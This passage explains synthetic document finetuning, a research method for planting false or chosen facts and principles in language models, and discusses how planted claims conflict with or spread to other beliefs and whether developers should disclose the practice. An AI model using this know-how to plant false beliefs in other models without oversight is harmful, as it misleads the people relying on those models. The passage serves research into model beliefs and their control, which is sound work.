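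Replacing a fact lets the developer control the model's answer, but the new fact conflicts with what the model has already learned. A change to the law of gravity affects the orbits of the planets, the length of a year and many textbook calculations. Slocum and colleagues used long descriptions partly because they can settle such questions as whether a year gets shorter or some other mechanism keeps it the same. No description can cover every consequence, and the remaining conflicts make the model's answer depend on the question, as happened with the false law of gravity.

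A developer could reduce the conflict by deleting the true statements before planting the false ones. Deep Ignorance did roughly this, since the models that read false biology were also trained on filtered data. Conflict with true knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain that failure, and the inconsistency of the documents is a more plausible explanation.

It is harder to predict how far a planted claim spreads to other beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* gives the example of a model trained on the claim that a new planet was discovered in 2025, which might then predict that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* measured a similar spread in political views by training models on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' answers shifted less on questions further from the training subject,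 but the training still affected their behavior in a practical task on gender bias.

The method trains a model to predict the documents whether or not their claims are true, and the model can learn a consistent set of false documents as easily as a consistent set of true ones. Slocum and colleagues planted true facts with the same procedure. Developers can also use it to teach principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss the rules the models should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which rules the documents had discussed.

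A developer could therefore use synthetic documents to correct a misconception. The cake experiment suggests that this can work, because the model started out with 350°F, much as another model might start out with a popular error, and it learned to assert and use the planted figure. But how easily a model learns a claim depends partly on how plausible it already finds the claim. A surprising truth might need more documents than a plausible falsehood, though this is an extrapolation, because all the claims in the plausibility analysis were false.

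The method's developers recommend caution in using it outside research, and advise companies that use it to tell the model they do. One of them compared this to a virology lecturer who warns students on the first day that the course will contain some false information, so that anyone who misuses it is more likely to fail. A critic answered that finetuning is one of the few ways developers can give a model information it has reason to trust. If a model learns that its developers sometimes use finetuning to plant falsehoods, it may also doubt corrections made the same way.
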